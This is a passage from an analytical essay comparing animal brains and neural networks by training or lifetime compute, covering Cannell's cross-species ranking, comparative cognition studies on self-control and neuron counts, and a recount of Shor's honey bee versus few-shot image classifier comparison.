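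Number precision is a smaller problem, but it has misled careful people. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever the format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which is about twice its speed on 16-bit numbers. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore roughly double the FLOP count for the same chips and training time, without the model learning twice as much.

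Nesov first guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models were pre-trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic. After McCandlish's statement, he decided that 16-bit was more likely and that the models were smaller and trained on less data. His new guesses of 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter give 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, avoided the problem by using the data centre's 16-bit speed, to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4. Brains have no number format, so precision can be matched only between networks. The choice of precision makes a twofold difference on most chips, and Nesov estimates a more than fourfold difference on Nvidia's newest design.

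Estimates of training compute need no correction for repeated data. D is the number of tokens processed, so a text processed four times counts four times. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia about three times, but less than half of its largest collection of web pages. The brain's total also includes repetition, because it counts every second, including those the brain may spend replaying the day's events during sleep. Repetition matters only when comparing how much data each learner had.

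### What belongs in the total

An animal's lifetime compute includes all the computation its own brain does while it learns, but none done by other brains. The same rule determines what to count in most of the unclear cases for networks.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case for inclusion. After pre-training, the model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good score, much as an animal learns by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models once used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for all later training. That changed in late 2024 with reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. Applying 6ND to the pre-training tokens alone will therefore underestimate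 a recent model's training compute. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token, because the model uses 2 FLOP per parameter to write each token and another 6 to learn from it. McCandlish's figure of under 10²⁶ includes this stage, according to backslashN.

Generated data can go either way. If a model writes its own practice problems, the writing is part of its training. If another model writes them, the work resembles that of a parent or a teacher, whose brain nobody adds to the child's total. (How much a network inherits from human text is a separate question, closer to that of evolution's share.)

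Distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one, is a harder case. Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's training should count. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 17 billion active parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Part of that training consisted of imitating Llama 4 Behemoth, whose own training took 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's preliminary estimate. Adding Behemoth's training makes Maverick's total about 25 times larger. The lifetime rule leaves it out, which is right for ranking Maverick as a learner, but building Maverick from scratch would take more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the teacher would have to be trained too.

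The count also excludes failed and exploratory runs, because they leave nothing in the final network's parameters. They are part of the researchers' search for a good design, which is more like evolution than childhood. Epoch AI estimates that the final run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost somewhat less than $500 million, and that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all research compute in 2024. If each dollar bought the same amount of computation, the widest count, which includes all of that research compute, is at least ten times the final run. It includes work on other models but omits experiments from earlier years. The narrowest count, which includes only the final run's forward passes, is a third of the final run. The widest and narrowest counts therefore differ by a factor of about thirty, so a model with a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be listed at anywhere from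 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

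## Ranking animals and networks by lifetime compute

If lifetime compute determines ability, a list of brains and networks ordered by lifetime compute should also be ordered by ability. Jacob Cannell made such a list in October 2022. Comparative psychologists, who give different species the same problems to solve, have better evidence on the animals in it.

### Seventeen systems on one scale

Cannell chose eight biological systems (six whole brains and two parts of brains) and nine artificial ones. He says he picked them "semi-randomly", based on their importance, well before he calculated anything. The exception is VPT, an OpenAI agent that plays the video game Minecraft, which he added in an edit.

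| Total operations | Brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | Roundworm | |
| 10¹⁴ | | Recognizer of handwritten digits |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ | | DQN (Atari games) |
| 10¹⁷ | Honey bee | |
| 5 × 10¹⁷ | | AlexNet (labels photographs) |
| 10¹⁹ | Lizard | |
| 4 × 10¹⁹ | | Deep Speech 2 (transcribes speech) |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | | AlphaGo (plays Go) |
| 10²¹ | Owl monkey, visual cortex only | CLIP (recognizes images) |
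| 2 × 10²¹ | Cat | |
| 2 × 10²² | Raven | |
| 5 × 10²² | | VPT (Minecraft) |
| 3 × 10²³ | | GPT-3 (language) |
| 6 × 10²³ | | Chinchilla (language) |
| 10²⁴ | Human, language areas only | |
| 10²⁵ | Human | |

He took most of the network totals from a 2022 survey by Sevilla and colleagues. An extra row at the bottom of his table covers the mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The mining used about 5 × 10²⁸ operations between 2018 and 2022, which is 5,000 times the human total, but these operations don't count because none of them went into learning.

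Cannell claims that total lifetime compute explains much of any ranking by intelligence that a committee of experts would produce, and far more of it than any other simple measure he knows of. He expects the experts to argue over close cases, such as a bottlenose dolphin and an American crow, but to agree that a person is more intelligent than a roundworm.

Cannell ranked the six animals himself, without a committee, and called the order obvious. He published no correlation or other measure of fit. He wrote that hundreds or thousands more systems could be added with essentially the same result, but he didn't add them.

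Some of his guesses don't match the totals. He suspected that most people would rank DQN around the honey bee or perhaps the lizard, and VPT around the cat. DQN's total is 1/25 of the bee's and 1/2,500 of the lizard's, while VPT's is 25 times the cat's. These errors are tolerable on a scale that spans fourteen orders of magnitude, but they run in opposite directions, so no fixed conversion rate between network operations and brain operations would remove both.

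The list also mixes generalists with specialists. Deep Speech 2 can only transcribe speech, yet it ranks above a lizard that finds food, escapes predators and courts mates. Cannell accepted that direct comparisons of such narrow systems are mostly meaningless.

### What six animals can establish

The order of the six whole animals is the strongest part of the list, since few people would dispute it. These are the figures behind it:

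| Animal | Synapses | Seconds to maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |
| Honey bee | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Raven | 2 × 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| Human | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |

The animals rank in the same order by synapse count, time to maturity and total compute, so a view that only brain size matters, or only the length of childhood, would fit the ranking equally well. Synapse count and time to maturity have a correlation of 0.96 on a logarithmic scale, so we can't tell from these animals whether total compute predicts anything that the two factors don't predict individually.

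From worm to human, the number of synapses rises by ten orders of magnitude and learning time by only four, so a ranking by total compute reflects brain size much more than learning time.

Even ranking by body weight puts only one pair in the wrong order, because a cat weighs more than a raven. Ranking by brain volume reverses the same pair, since a cat's brain is roughly twice the size of a raven's. If ravens really are more intelligent than cats, ranking by synapses and learning time orders them correctly, but this is only one pair, and nobody had scored the two animals on a common test for this purpose.

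### Is a Minecraft player as clever as a cat?

Cannell's scale implied that AI should have reached the level of a cat, and perhaps of a raven, by 2022, and VPT was his best candidate for such a system. It had imitated 70,000 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, about eight years' worth, and then practised by trial and error until it could craft diamond tools, which takes a long chain of steps.

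Cannell first wrote that VPT played as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was helping organize a competition for Minecraft agents, replied that this seemed "wildly false". Entrants could start from VPT, and if it had played like a person, a little more training would have been enough for any of the competition's tasks. Cannell read the rules, conceded the point and narrowed his claim to crafting diamond tools.

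Shah also placed VPT well below a cat. Cannell asked him to imagine a realistic game in which the player is a cat and the network can imitate recordings from cameras on real cats' heads. He asked whether VPT's method could learn to play it well with about the same compute. Shah thought it couldn't if the game was as varied as the real world. He also suspected that VPT had memorized the most common human strategies and couldn't plan much. Cannell answered that many house cats see little beyond the inside of one house, and that cats aren't great at inventing strategies either.

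The disagreement narrowed once Cannell explained that he mainly meant the cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of its brain. Older parts of the brain supply ready-made movements such as walking and jumping, along with the urge to chase small objects, so the cortex has less to learn. Shah agreed that calling VPT cat-level made more sense if the compute total leaves out inborn systems that make the cat's task easier. He had been comparing VPT with the whole animal, including those inborn systems.

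Another reader objected that a patient trainer can teach a cat to obey commands and perform tricks, and that VPT could never learn these. Cannell accepted that the cat's brain is more general, but doubted that a cat is more capable "in the sense that matters for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). His imaginary committee was supposed to apply a different standard.

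Another objection concerned two Google networks. The language model PaLM used 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in total, more than the human language areas, yet the objector thought it far below human level. He also thought Gato, which plays games, captions pictures and controls a robot arm, less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell replied that PaLM was clearly better than GPT-3 and perhaps comparable to the language areas, the only part of the brain he would compare it with. He put Gato closer to a raven, without looking up how much compute it had used. Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so its total is roughly 4 × 10²¹, twice the cat's and a fifth of the raven's. The objector's and Cannell's rankings of Gato differ by a factor of about 2,000 on Cannell's scale, which shows how little one can conclude from the scale without an independent ranking.

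Cannell also softened the claim as he defended it. In the post he had written that capability is "simply proportional" to the total. In the comments he said he was predicting only a correlation, and that even a weak one would be strong evidence because the model is so simple and the possible data so plentiful. He added that many networks would use more compute than a human brain without becoming generally intelligent. A weak correlation is more plausible, but it gives little reason to expect a particular network with a raven's total to be as capable as a raven.

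### Self-control in 36 species

Scoring many species on the same task ranks them better than asking experts for their impressions. In 2007 the psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments on primates into a general score for each genus, or group of closely related species. Whole-brain size predicted the score better than measures that adjust for body size, such as the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body weight.

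Deaner told Grand Valley State University, where he worked, that the study had too few species to settle the question, and that some correction for body size is probably necessary because larger animals have more nerve signals to handle. A later critique, *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, points out that in the same data body size appears to predict ability better than brain size does. This pattern more likely reflects poor data, which the critique also alleges, or some other trait that large primates share, than a direct effect of body size. One candidate is learning time, since large primates grow up slowly.

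Seven years later, *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014) reported the biggest experiment, which tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then watches the experimenter move it to container B, and fails if it searches under A. Absolute brain volume again predicted performance best, far better than brain volume adjusted for body mass.

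Only seven of the species were birds, and none belonged to the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, giving each bird ten trials. The table sets their results beside some of the earlier ones:

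| Species | Correct (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368 |
| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97 | 5.2 |
| Coyote | 95 | 85 |
| Gorilla | 94 | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 | 89 |
| Dog | 79 | 87 |
| Gray wolf | 77 | 127 |
| Western scrub jay | 77 | 2.9 |

Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, with brains about ninety times smaller. Lifetime compute doesn't predict this result either. A jackdaw has about a billion neurons and matures in about two years, so its total by Cannell's method is around 6 × 10²¹, while a gorilla's is around 10²⁴. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, drew attention to the fact that larger brains went with higher scores among the ten bird species tested, even though birds equaled primates with far larger brains.

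The task itself may explain some of this. Chimpanzees and ravens both got full marks, so their scores don't show which of them is better at anything harder. Coyotes beat wolves by 18 points, although the two are close relatives and the wolf has the larger brain. Experience with transparent surfaces matters too. Four of the earlier bird species improved significantly over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning what a clear tube is. The ravens, crows and jackdaws, however, had lived with transparent objects since they were young.

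Later studies added more exceptions. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that great tits, whose brains weigh about a gram, chose correctly about 80 percent of the time, as often as rhesus macaques. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*, parrots scored much worse than crows, although they have large brains for birds and do well on other difficult problems. Their low scores could reflect poor motor self-regulation or a flaw in the task.

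It is also doubtful that the two tasks measure self-control, or even the same thing. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) objected that MacLean's results offer no insight into the evolution of self-control. Kabadayi and colleagues agree with Beran that the tasks test only whether an animal can hold back a movement. They define self-control as giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2025) reanalysed data on five supposed tests of inhibition in seven primate species, which is very few for such an analysis. Based on performance, the tests fell into two groups, one that included the A-not-B task and another made up of tasks that involve reaching around obstacles, much like the cylinder task. More strikingly, the paper found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat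 chance on the A-not-B task across MacLean's whole sample. But each animal had just one trial, and Kabadayi and colleagues object that searching under a third container, which was never baited, also counted as a failure of self-control.

### Counting neurons

Neuron counts explain some differences in animals' abilities that brain volume can't. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts cells by dissolving brain tissue and sampling the nuclei left in the liquid. She has found that brains of equal size can contain very different numbers of neurons. Bird brains are especially dense with them. Her group argues in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* that the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the equivalent part of a bird's brain, is a major determinant of a species' abilities, and that this is why crows can match monkeys.

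Neuron counts explain only part of the puzzle. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in the relevant region and a rhesus macaque about 1.7 billion, so they differ much less in neuron count than in brain volume. But the raven still scored 20 points higher than the macaque on the cylinder task, and the jackdaw, with about half a billion neurons, scored 17 points higher.

Some carnivores seem to perform better than their neuron counts would suggest. In one experiment, zoo animals from 39 carnivore species tried to open a puzzle box containing food. Species with large brains for their body size were more successful, and those with large brains in absolute terms also tended to do better. Bears did best, although a brown bear's cortex has only about as many neurons as a cat's, in a brain many times larger. Their strong paws may have helped them open the box.

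How densely neurons are packed might matter as well as how many there are. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* compares how finely 33 species of birds and mammals can tell larger quantities from smaller ones, and finds that the density of neurons in the cortex is one of the best predictors of this ability. A synapse count would not capture this effect unless denser tissue also had more synapses.

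The case for neuron counts is therefore reasonable, at least among warm-blooded animals, but the evidence is much noisier than a single ranking suggests. *Beyond Brain Size* (Logan, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argues that the problem starts with the behavioural data, because researchers rarely check whether their measures of intelligence are valid. For instance, rooks make and use tools very well in the laboratory but are not known to use them in the wild, so a ranking based on field reports would place them low. Logan also tried to count the innovations of New Caledonian crows by the standard method and found that many of the behaviours were new only to the observers.

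### Speed of learning

Lifetime compute is meant to measure how much learning an animal has done, so tests of how quickly it learns something new ought to be especially relevant. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) collects many of these tests. In an oddity task, the learner sees three objects and finds food under the one that differs from the others. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy, and monkeys 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still choosing at random after 4,800 trials. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials, and six-year-olds 96.

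Memory varies in a similar way. Pigeons took 700 sessions to learn 1,000 pictures, and baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. People can learn more than 2,500 in an experiment lasting about five hours.

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute these differences to information capacity, the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They reject the idea that humans owe their intelligence to one special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to understand other minds, because other animals show at least a little of each supposedly unique ability. Apes, for example, can work out what another animal sees, and chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can solve simple analogies. On their theory, a larger capacity lets a brain detect longer and more complicated patterns. In one model they describe, a learner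 that can hold no more than four or five items in memory finds almost no patterns in a sequence, because a short sequence is as easy to memorize as to summarize by a rule.

This supports Cannell's view that human brains are scaled-up versions of other primates' brains. It doesn't support using the lifetime total, because capacity is a rate. A chimpanzee's brain has a little over a quarter of the volume of a person's. If it also computes at a little over a quarter of the speed, then by the age of 15 it has done about as much computing as a child of four. Yet the child learned the oddity task in about a tenth as many trials as the chimpanzee.

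That comparison is imperfect because the child had language and a lifetime among people who invent puzzles, and the experiments may have differed in ways that favoured children. But it counts against the idea that a slow brain can make up for its slowness by learning for longer, which is what multiplying C by T implies. Human advantages in self-control also appear by age two or three, long before most of the lifetime compute has accumulated.

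### Elephants and pilot whales

Some elephants and whales have much larger brains than people and also grow up slowly, so they are hard cases for lifetime compute as well as for brain size. Cannell discusses both, but his figure of 2.6 × 10⁹ neurons for the elephant, which he describes as about three times the human number, is a misprint for 2.6 × 10¹¹. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, about three times the human average.

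Of those neurons, 97.5 percent are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, about a third of the human figure. Cannell's explanation relies on this. Because neurons in the cerebellum have so few synapses, an elephant probably has fewer synapses than a person despite having more neurons. With 9,000 synapses for each cortical neuron, as in the mapped fragment of human cortex, it would have about 5 × 10¹³. If it matures at about 12, or 4 × 10⁸ seconds, its total is

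5 × 10¹³ × 100 × 4 × 10⁸ = 2 × 10²⁴,

a fifth of Cannell's total for a person and a hundred times his total for a raven.

That ranking is plausible for an elephant, but it depends heavily on the method. Cannell's usual 1,000 synapses per neuron would give the elephant a total of 10²⁵, the same as a person's.

There have been too few tests of elephants to say which figure fits better. Elephants use tools, have complex social lives and can recognize themselves in mirrors. Cantlon and Piantadosi list them among the animals with the most self-control, but in Dunbar and Shultz's reanalysis the elephants did no better than chance on the A-not-B task.

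The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is a harder case because its cortex has so many neurons. Cannell cites a count of 37 billion, against 15 billion for a person. The whale count comes from stained tissue slices, a method that gives about 20 billion for people, so the whale has a little under twice as many. Cannell points out that the whales reach sexual maturity about 50 percent faster than people. If that means in two thirds of the time, and the neurons are equally well connected, a pilot whale's total compute at maturity is about 1.25 times a person's. If the human total instead runs to age 30, as in Cannell's comparison, the whale's total is about half the human one. Either way, the two are equal within the error of the method.

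Lifetime compute therefore can't explain why people have technology and pilot whales don't, and Cannell proposes other causes. The open ocean offers less to learn from and few chances to use tools. A huge animal can also support a large brain more easily, so there is less selection pressure for every part of it to be useful. Finally, he thinks early humans crossed a threshold at which they could reliably pass on discoveries through language. Each brain could then learn from a condensed record of what earlier generations had learned, which made larger brains and longer childhoods even more valuable.

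These explanations could all be true. Whales have no hands, for example, so they might be far more intelligent than their lack of tools suggests. But the explanations make the original claim difficult to test, because when an animal has as much lifetime compute as a human but no human achievements, someone can always attribute this to a poor environment or a threshold the animal hasn't reached.

### Separating brain size from learning time

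A proper test would treat the two factors as separate predictors. With a score for each species on a broad set of tasks, a researcher could fit

score = a × log C + b × log T + constant.

Since log P = log C + log T, Cannell's rule requires a and b to be equal. If only brain size matters, b will be close to zero.

Estimating b is difficult because the factors usually rise together, so the useful species are those in which they don't. Using data on more than 700 species of birds and mammals, Herculano-Houzel reported in 2019 that species with more cortical neurons mature later and live longer. Logan and colleagues note that the link between relative brain size and lifespan is missing in lemurs and lorises, and that where it exists it may simply reflect the time a large brain takes to grow.

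Comparisons within a species hold learning time nearly fixed. Breeders have produced guppy lines that differ by about 15 percent in relative brain size. The larger-brained fish did better on some learning tasks, although Logan and colleagues stress that most benefits depended on the test or the sex of the fish. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), part of a dispute over the brains of extinct animals, cites guppies as evidence that extra neurons help, mice as evidence that they don't, and humans as a case of moderate but inconsistent benefit. Dogs are a larger natural experiment, since breeds differ greatly in brain size but much less in how long they take to grow up. In tests of more than 7,000 pet dogs, larger-brained breeds had better short-term memory and self-control, but results for other abilities were mixed. So *a* is probably only slightly above zero over such small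 differences in size.

Evidence about b is scarcer. Bears and cats have similar numbers of cortical neurons, but bears take several times as long to mature and did better at the puzzle box. This is suggestive, but the two also differ in strength, diet and brain volume. A stronger design would compare many pairs of close relatives with similar neuron counts but different ages at maturity, and give them equal experience of the materials. The tasks would have to be hard enough that apes and ravens don't all get perfect scores, and the scorers shouldn't know the animals' compute totals.

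Distantly related animals can provide more extreme contrasts. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons and matures in about a year. A tuatara, a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand, takes about 15 years to mature and, if its brain is like that of Cannell's lizard, has about a fiftieth as many neurons. By his method, lifetime compute is about 1.5 × 10²¹ for the octopus and 5 × 10²⁰ for the tuatara, close enough that the two animals should be about equally capable. If octopuses were far better learners across a fair range of tasks, that would be evidence that brain size matters more than time.

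Periodical cicadas are an even simpler test of the rule. Some spend 17 years underground, sucking sap from roots, before they become adults. If such a cicada had as many synapses as a honey bee, its lifetime total would be 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, five times the lizard's, even though there is almost nothing for it to learn underground.

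## Comparing learners on the same task

Giving an animal and a network the same task lets researchers score both in the same unit, such as the percentage of correct choices. The result is narrow, but researchers don't have to agree on what intelligence is or decide how a cat's hunting compares with a program's Minecraft play, as they would to rank animals and networks on one general scale.

The choice of task can still determine which learner looks more efficient. A person adding two six-digit numbers uses a brain that runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a couple of seconds, while a computer needs one FLOP. That gap is little evidence of how efficiently brains compute, because natural selection never shaped them for long sums. Tasks that brains did evolve to do bias the comparison in the animal's favor. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a robot that had to learn to walk from scratch would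 look inefficient by comparison.

A fair task uses abilities that the animal needs in the wild but requires it to do something it has never done. The experimenter also has to know what each learner has already seen. This is easy for a network, because its developers chose its training data, but hard for most animals.

### Honey bees in a maze

In 2021, Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, set out to check a suggestion in Cotra's report that computer vision programs were about as capable as bees on visual tasks and used similar amounts of compute. To compare them, Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which the learner gets one or a few example pictures of each category.

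Honey bees suit such experiments because researchers can mark individual bees and train them with sugar water. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) reviews experiments in which bees learned to apply rules such as "same", "different" and "above", and to do simple arithmetic. Shor relied on a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University, which used some of the most natural pictures in the literature.

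Zhang's bees flew into a maze and passed through a hole in a sample picture. They then faced four more pictures on a far wall, each with a tube in the middle, and only the tube in the correct picture led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube a bee landed on as her choice, so a bee choosing at random would be right 25 percent of the time.

The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly 60 percent of the time. The researchers then tested them with four new pictures, of which the correct one matched the sample only in category. The bees still chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, although nobody had trained them to match categories. They also matched categories when the researchers removed the colours.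 When all the pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, so they weren't smelling the sugar.

Zhang and colleagues did not conclude that bees have a concept of a landscape. Every landscape had blue sky above a horizon, and a bee could match pictures by comparing a few such features.

Shor thought the task was a reasonable compromise, since bees find food by sight but don't normally see printed photographs of bushland. Its weak point is the bees' prior exposure, because Zhang's team chose categories that probably matter to a foraging bee and left open whether bees had evolved to recognize them. If they had, one might expect them to do best with flowers, but Shor saw no sign of that.

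### The network

To compare the bees with a neural network, Shor needed a network with similar accuracy on similar pictures. Shor estimated from the maze's dimensions that bees saw each picture at a resolution of about 20 × 20 pixels. The closest standard test was CIFAR-FS, a set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs. Networks usually choose among five categories in this test, and Shor estimated that the bees' 60 percent accuracy with four choices is equivalent to about 55 percent with five.

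The networks on Shor's list scored between about 70 and 90 percent. Shor picked the one with the lowest score. *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) describes this network, which reached 72.8 percent. It has two parts. The first turns a picture into a list of numbers that describe its features. The second is a simple classifier, which the program fits from scratch to the examples of each new task. In each of thousands of practice tasks, the program draws five categories, fits the classifier to a few labelled pictures, tests it on other pictures and adjusts the first part to reduce the errors. The final test uses 20 categories that the network has never seen.

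The match in accuracy is loose and depends on how unfamiliar the new categories are. Lee and colleagues also tested the same design on FC100, which uses photographs from the same collection but takes its test categories from different broad groups than its training categories. The score fell to 47.2 percent, below the bees' adjusted 55 percent. Nobody knows which of the two tests better matches how unfamiliar landscapes and plant stems are to a bee.

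### Does the thousandfold gap survive?

Shor estimated the bee's compute from Carlsmith's figures. The whole brain comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Shor counted only the mushroom bodies, the bee's main centres for learning, which contain about a third of its neurons, and guessed that a choice takes five seconds:

4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 s = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

For the network, Shor scaled down the published compute of a different network, ResNet-18, to account for the smaller picture and fewer layers. This gave 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousandth of the estimate for the bee. Shor noted that a direct count from the architecture would probably be more accurate.

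Lee and colleagues describe their network in enough detail to count its multiplications. It has four blocks of three layers, and it halves the picture's width and height after each block. Each layer slides filters over the picture, and each filter covers a 3 × 3 patch at a time. In the second layer, each of 64 filters multiplies 64 values at each of the patch's nine points, at each of 32 × 32 positions, which takes 64 × 64 × 9 × 1,024 ≈ 38 million multiplications.

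| Block | Picture size | Filters per layer | Multiplications (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 142 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 147 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 147 |

The total is about 5 × 10⁸ multiplications and as many additions, or 10⁹ FLOP, which is fifty times Shor's figure. Most of the difference arises because ResNet-18 shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height before the main layers, while this network starts at full size and so has sixteen times as many positions to process.

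The gap is therefore about twentyfold. This comparison favors the network, because its 10⁹ FLOP cover only the picture it has to classify, while the bee's five seconds include looking at the sample and the four choices. Including the network's five example pictures raises its total to 6 × 10⁹ FLOP and reduces the gap to about threefold.

A threefold gap is far too small to measure this way. With Carlsmith's lowest and highest parameters, the bee's choice takes anywhere from 3 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹² FLOP, and the network's total is inside that range. The one-third share is also doubtful, because much of a bee's visual processing happens in the optic lobes, which Shor left out. So the evidence doesn't support the thousandfold gap or show which of the two is more efficient. It still counts against a difference of many orders of magnitude, which is roughly what Cotra's report claimed.

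### The cost of a choice and the cost of learning

All these figures are for making one choice. Lifetime and training compute measure something else, the cost of becoming able to make it.

The network's training is easy to estimate. It ran for 21 rounds of 1,000 practice tasks, with 55 pictures in each task, and learning from a picture takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it:

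21 × 1,000 × 55 × 3 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

There are two ways to count the bee's compute. Her 80 training visits, at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP each, come to 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP, about a two-thousandth of the network's total. But she arrived already able to see, fly and tell flowers apart, while the network started from random numbers. Her lifetime total of roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP, about three times the network's, includes that earlier learning, but it also includes learning to navigate, recognize smells and do everything else a bee does. The choice of total determines whether the bee used far less compute than the network or somewhat more, and the maze experiment gives no reason to prefer either total.

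### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah liked the study but thought it favoured the network, because a program built for one task should beat an animal that evolved to do many. He also gave three specific reasons. Bees use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth as well as to classify things. They are probably also more general classifiers, and might cope with stylized drawings that the network would misclassify. And a bee that lands on the wrong picture may have recognized the right one but wanted to do something else.

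Another reader doubted the second reason, recalling that bees had seemed surprisingly narrow. Shor agreed with Shah about it, because bees classify abstract shapes quite well.

Zhang's results offer some support for the third. The bees did no better at finding an identical picture than at finding one of the same category, which suggests that something other than categorizing limited them. Shor blamed the low resolution, but wandering attention would have the same effect. Scores also varied between individuals. Zhang's team published two bees' results separately, and on the newest set of pictures one bee chose correctly on 26 of 34 visits (76 percent) and the other on 29 of 34 (85 percent).

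Shor tentatively concluded from the bee study that if a network needs a thousandth of a bee's compute, a transformative model might need a thousandth of a human brain's. Shah's "wild guess" was a twentieth, or 50 times as much, because he expected transformative tasks to demand much more breadth than sorting photographs, though less than a person has. Applying the same correction to the recounted twentyfold gap between bee and network gives a model that needs about two and a half times as much compute as the brain. Both numbers are guesses, but one arithmetic step changes the answer from less compute than the brain to more, so the bee study is poor support for a claim that AI will need much less compute than people do.

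### Bees that move to see

Shor assumed that a bee takes in a picture roughly as a camera does. In 2025, two studies from a British group gave reasons to doubt this assumption.

In *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (2025), MaBouDi, Richter and colleagues trained 40 bumblebees to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign and filmed them with high-speed cameras. From the arena entrance, the bees flew to the correct pattern no more often than chance. They decided only after flying up to a pattern and scanning part of it, usually the lower half, from one to five centimetres away. By the end of training, they chose correctly at least 92 percent of the time. When the researchers showed only the top halves of the patterns, the bees could no longer choose.

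Honey bees had failed at the same task in an earlier experiment, in which they had to decide from a fixed distance. That experiment used a different species and a different apparatus, and an animal's score depends partly on the apparatus. The apparatus may also have made Zhang's 60 percent too low, since Shor believed that the bees chose from the chamber before the pictures.

The bumblebees spent about 1.5 seconds on each pattern. By Shor's method, a honey bee that spent that long on one picture in Zhang's maze would use 6 × 10⁹ FLOP, and one that spent that long on each of the five would use 3 × 10¹⁰. Shor's guess of five seconds was sensible.

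The second study asked what the scanning achieves. MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, built a simulation of the bee's visual system that views a pattern as five overlapping patches, one after another, as if flying past it. The simulated bee first adjusted its connections by scanning pictures of flowers and natural scenes, without any reward, and then learned the plus and multiplication signs. Its accuracy depended heavily on how it moved:

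| How the simulated bee looked | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Scanned the lower half at a real bee's speed | at least 96% |
| Scanned at three times that speed | 70% |
| Scanned the whole pattern at a real bee's speed | 60–63% |
| Stayed still | 60% |

The simulated bee that stayed still used the same network and also processed five patches, but all five were identical. Moving therefore raised accuracy without any extra computation in the visual system. The gain came from passing slowly over the part of the pattern where the two signs are easiest to tell apart. Scanning the whole pattern was hardly better than staying still.

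A still animal or camera would probably need a larger network to do as well, but MaBouDi and colleagues did not build one to find out how much larger. Their simulation also leaves out the computation needed for steering. It failed at a harder task that real bees can learn, which requires remembering how stripes are arranged in the four quarters of a pattern.

The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* quotes Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, calling the number of neurons needed for such tasks "staggeringly small". The study's simulation could tell human faces apart with 36 neurons in the last stage of its visual system, but not with 16. A compute estimate must also include the thousands of simulated light receptors and hundreds of other neurons that feed into those 36.

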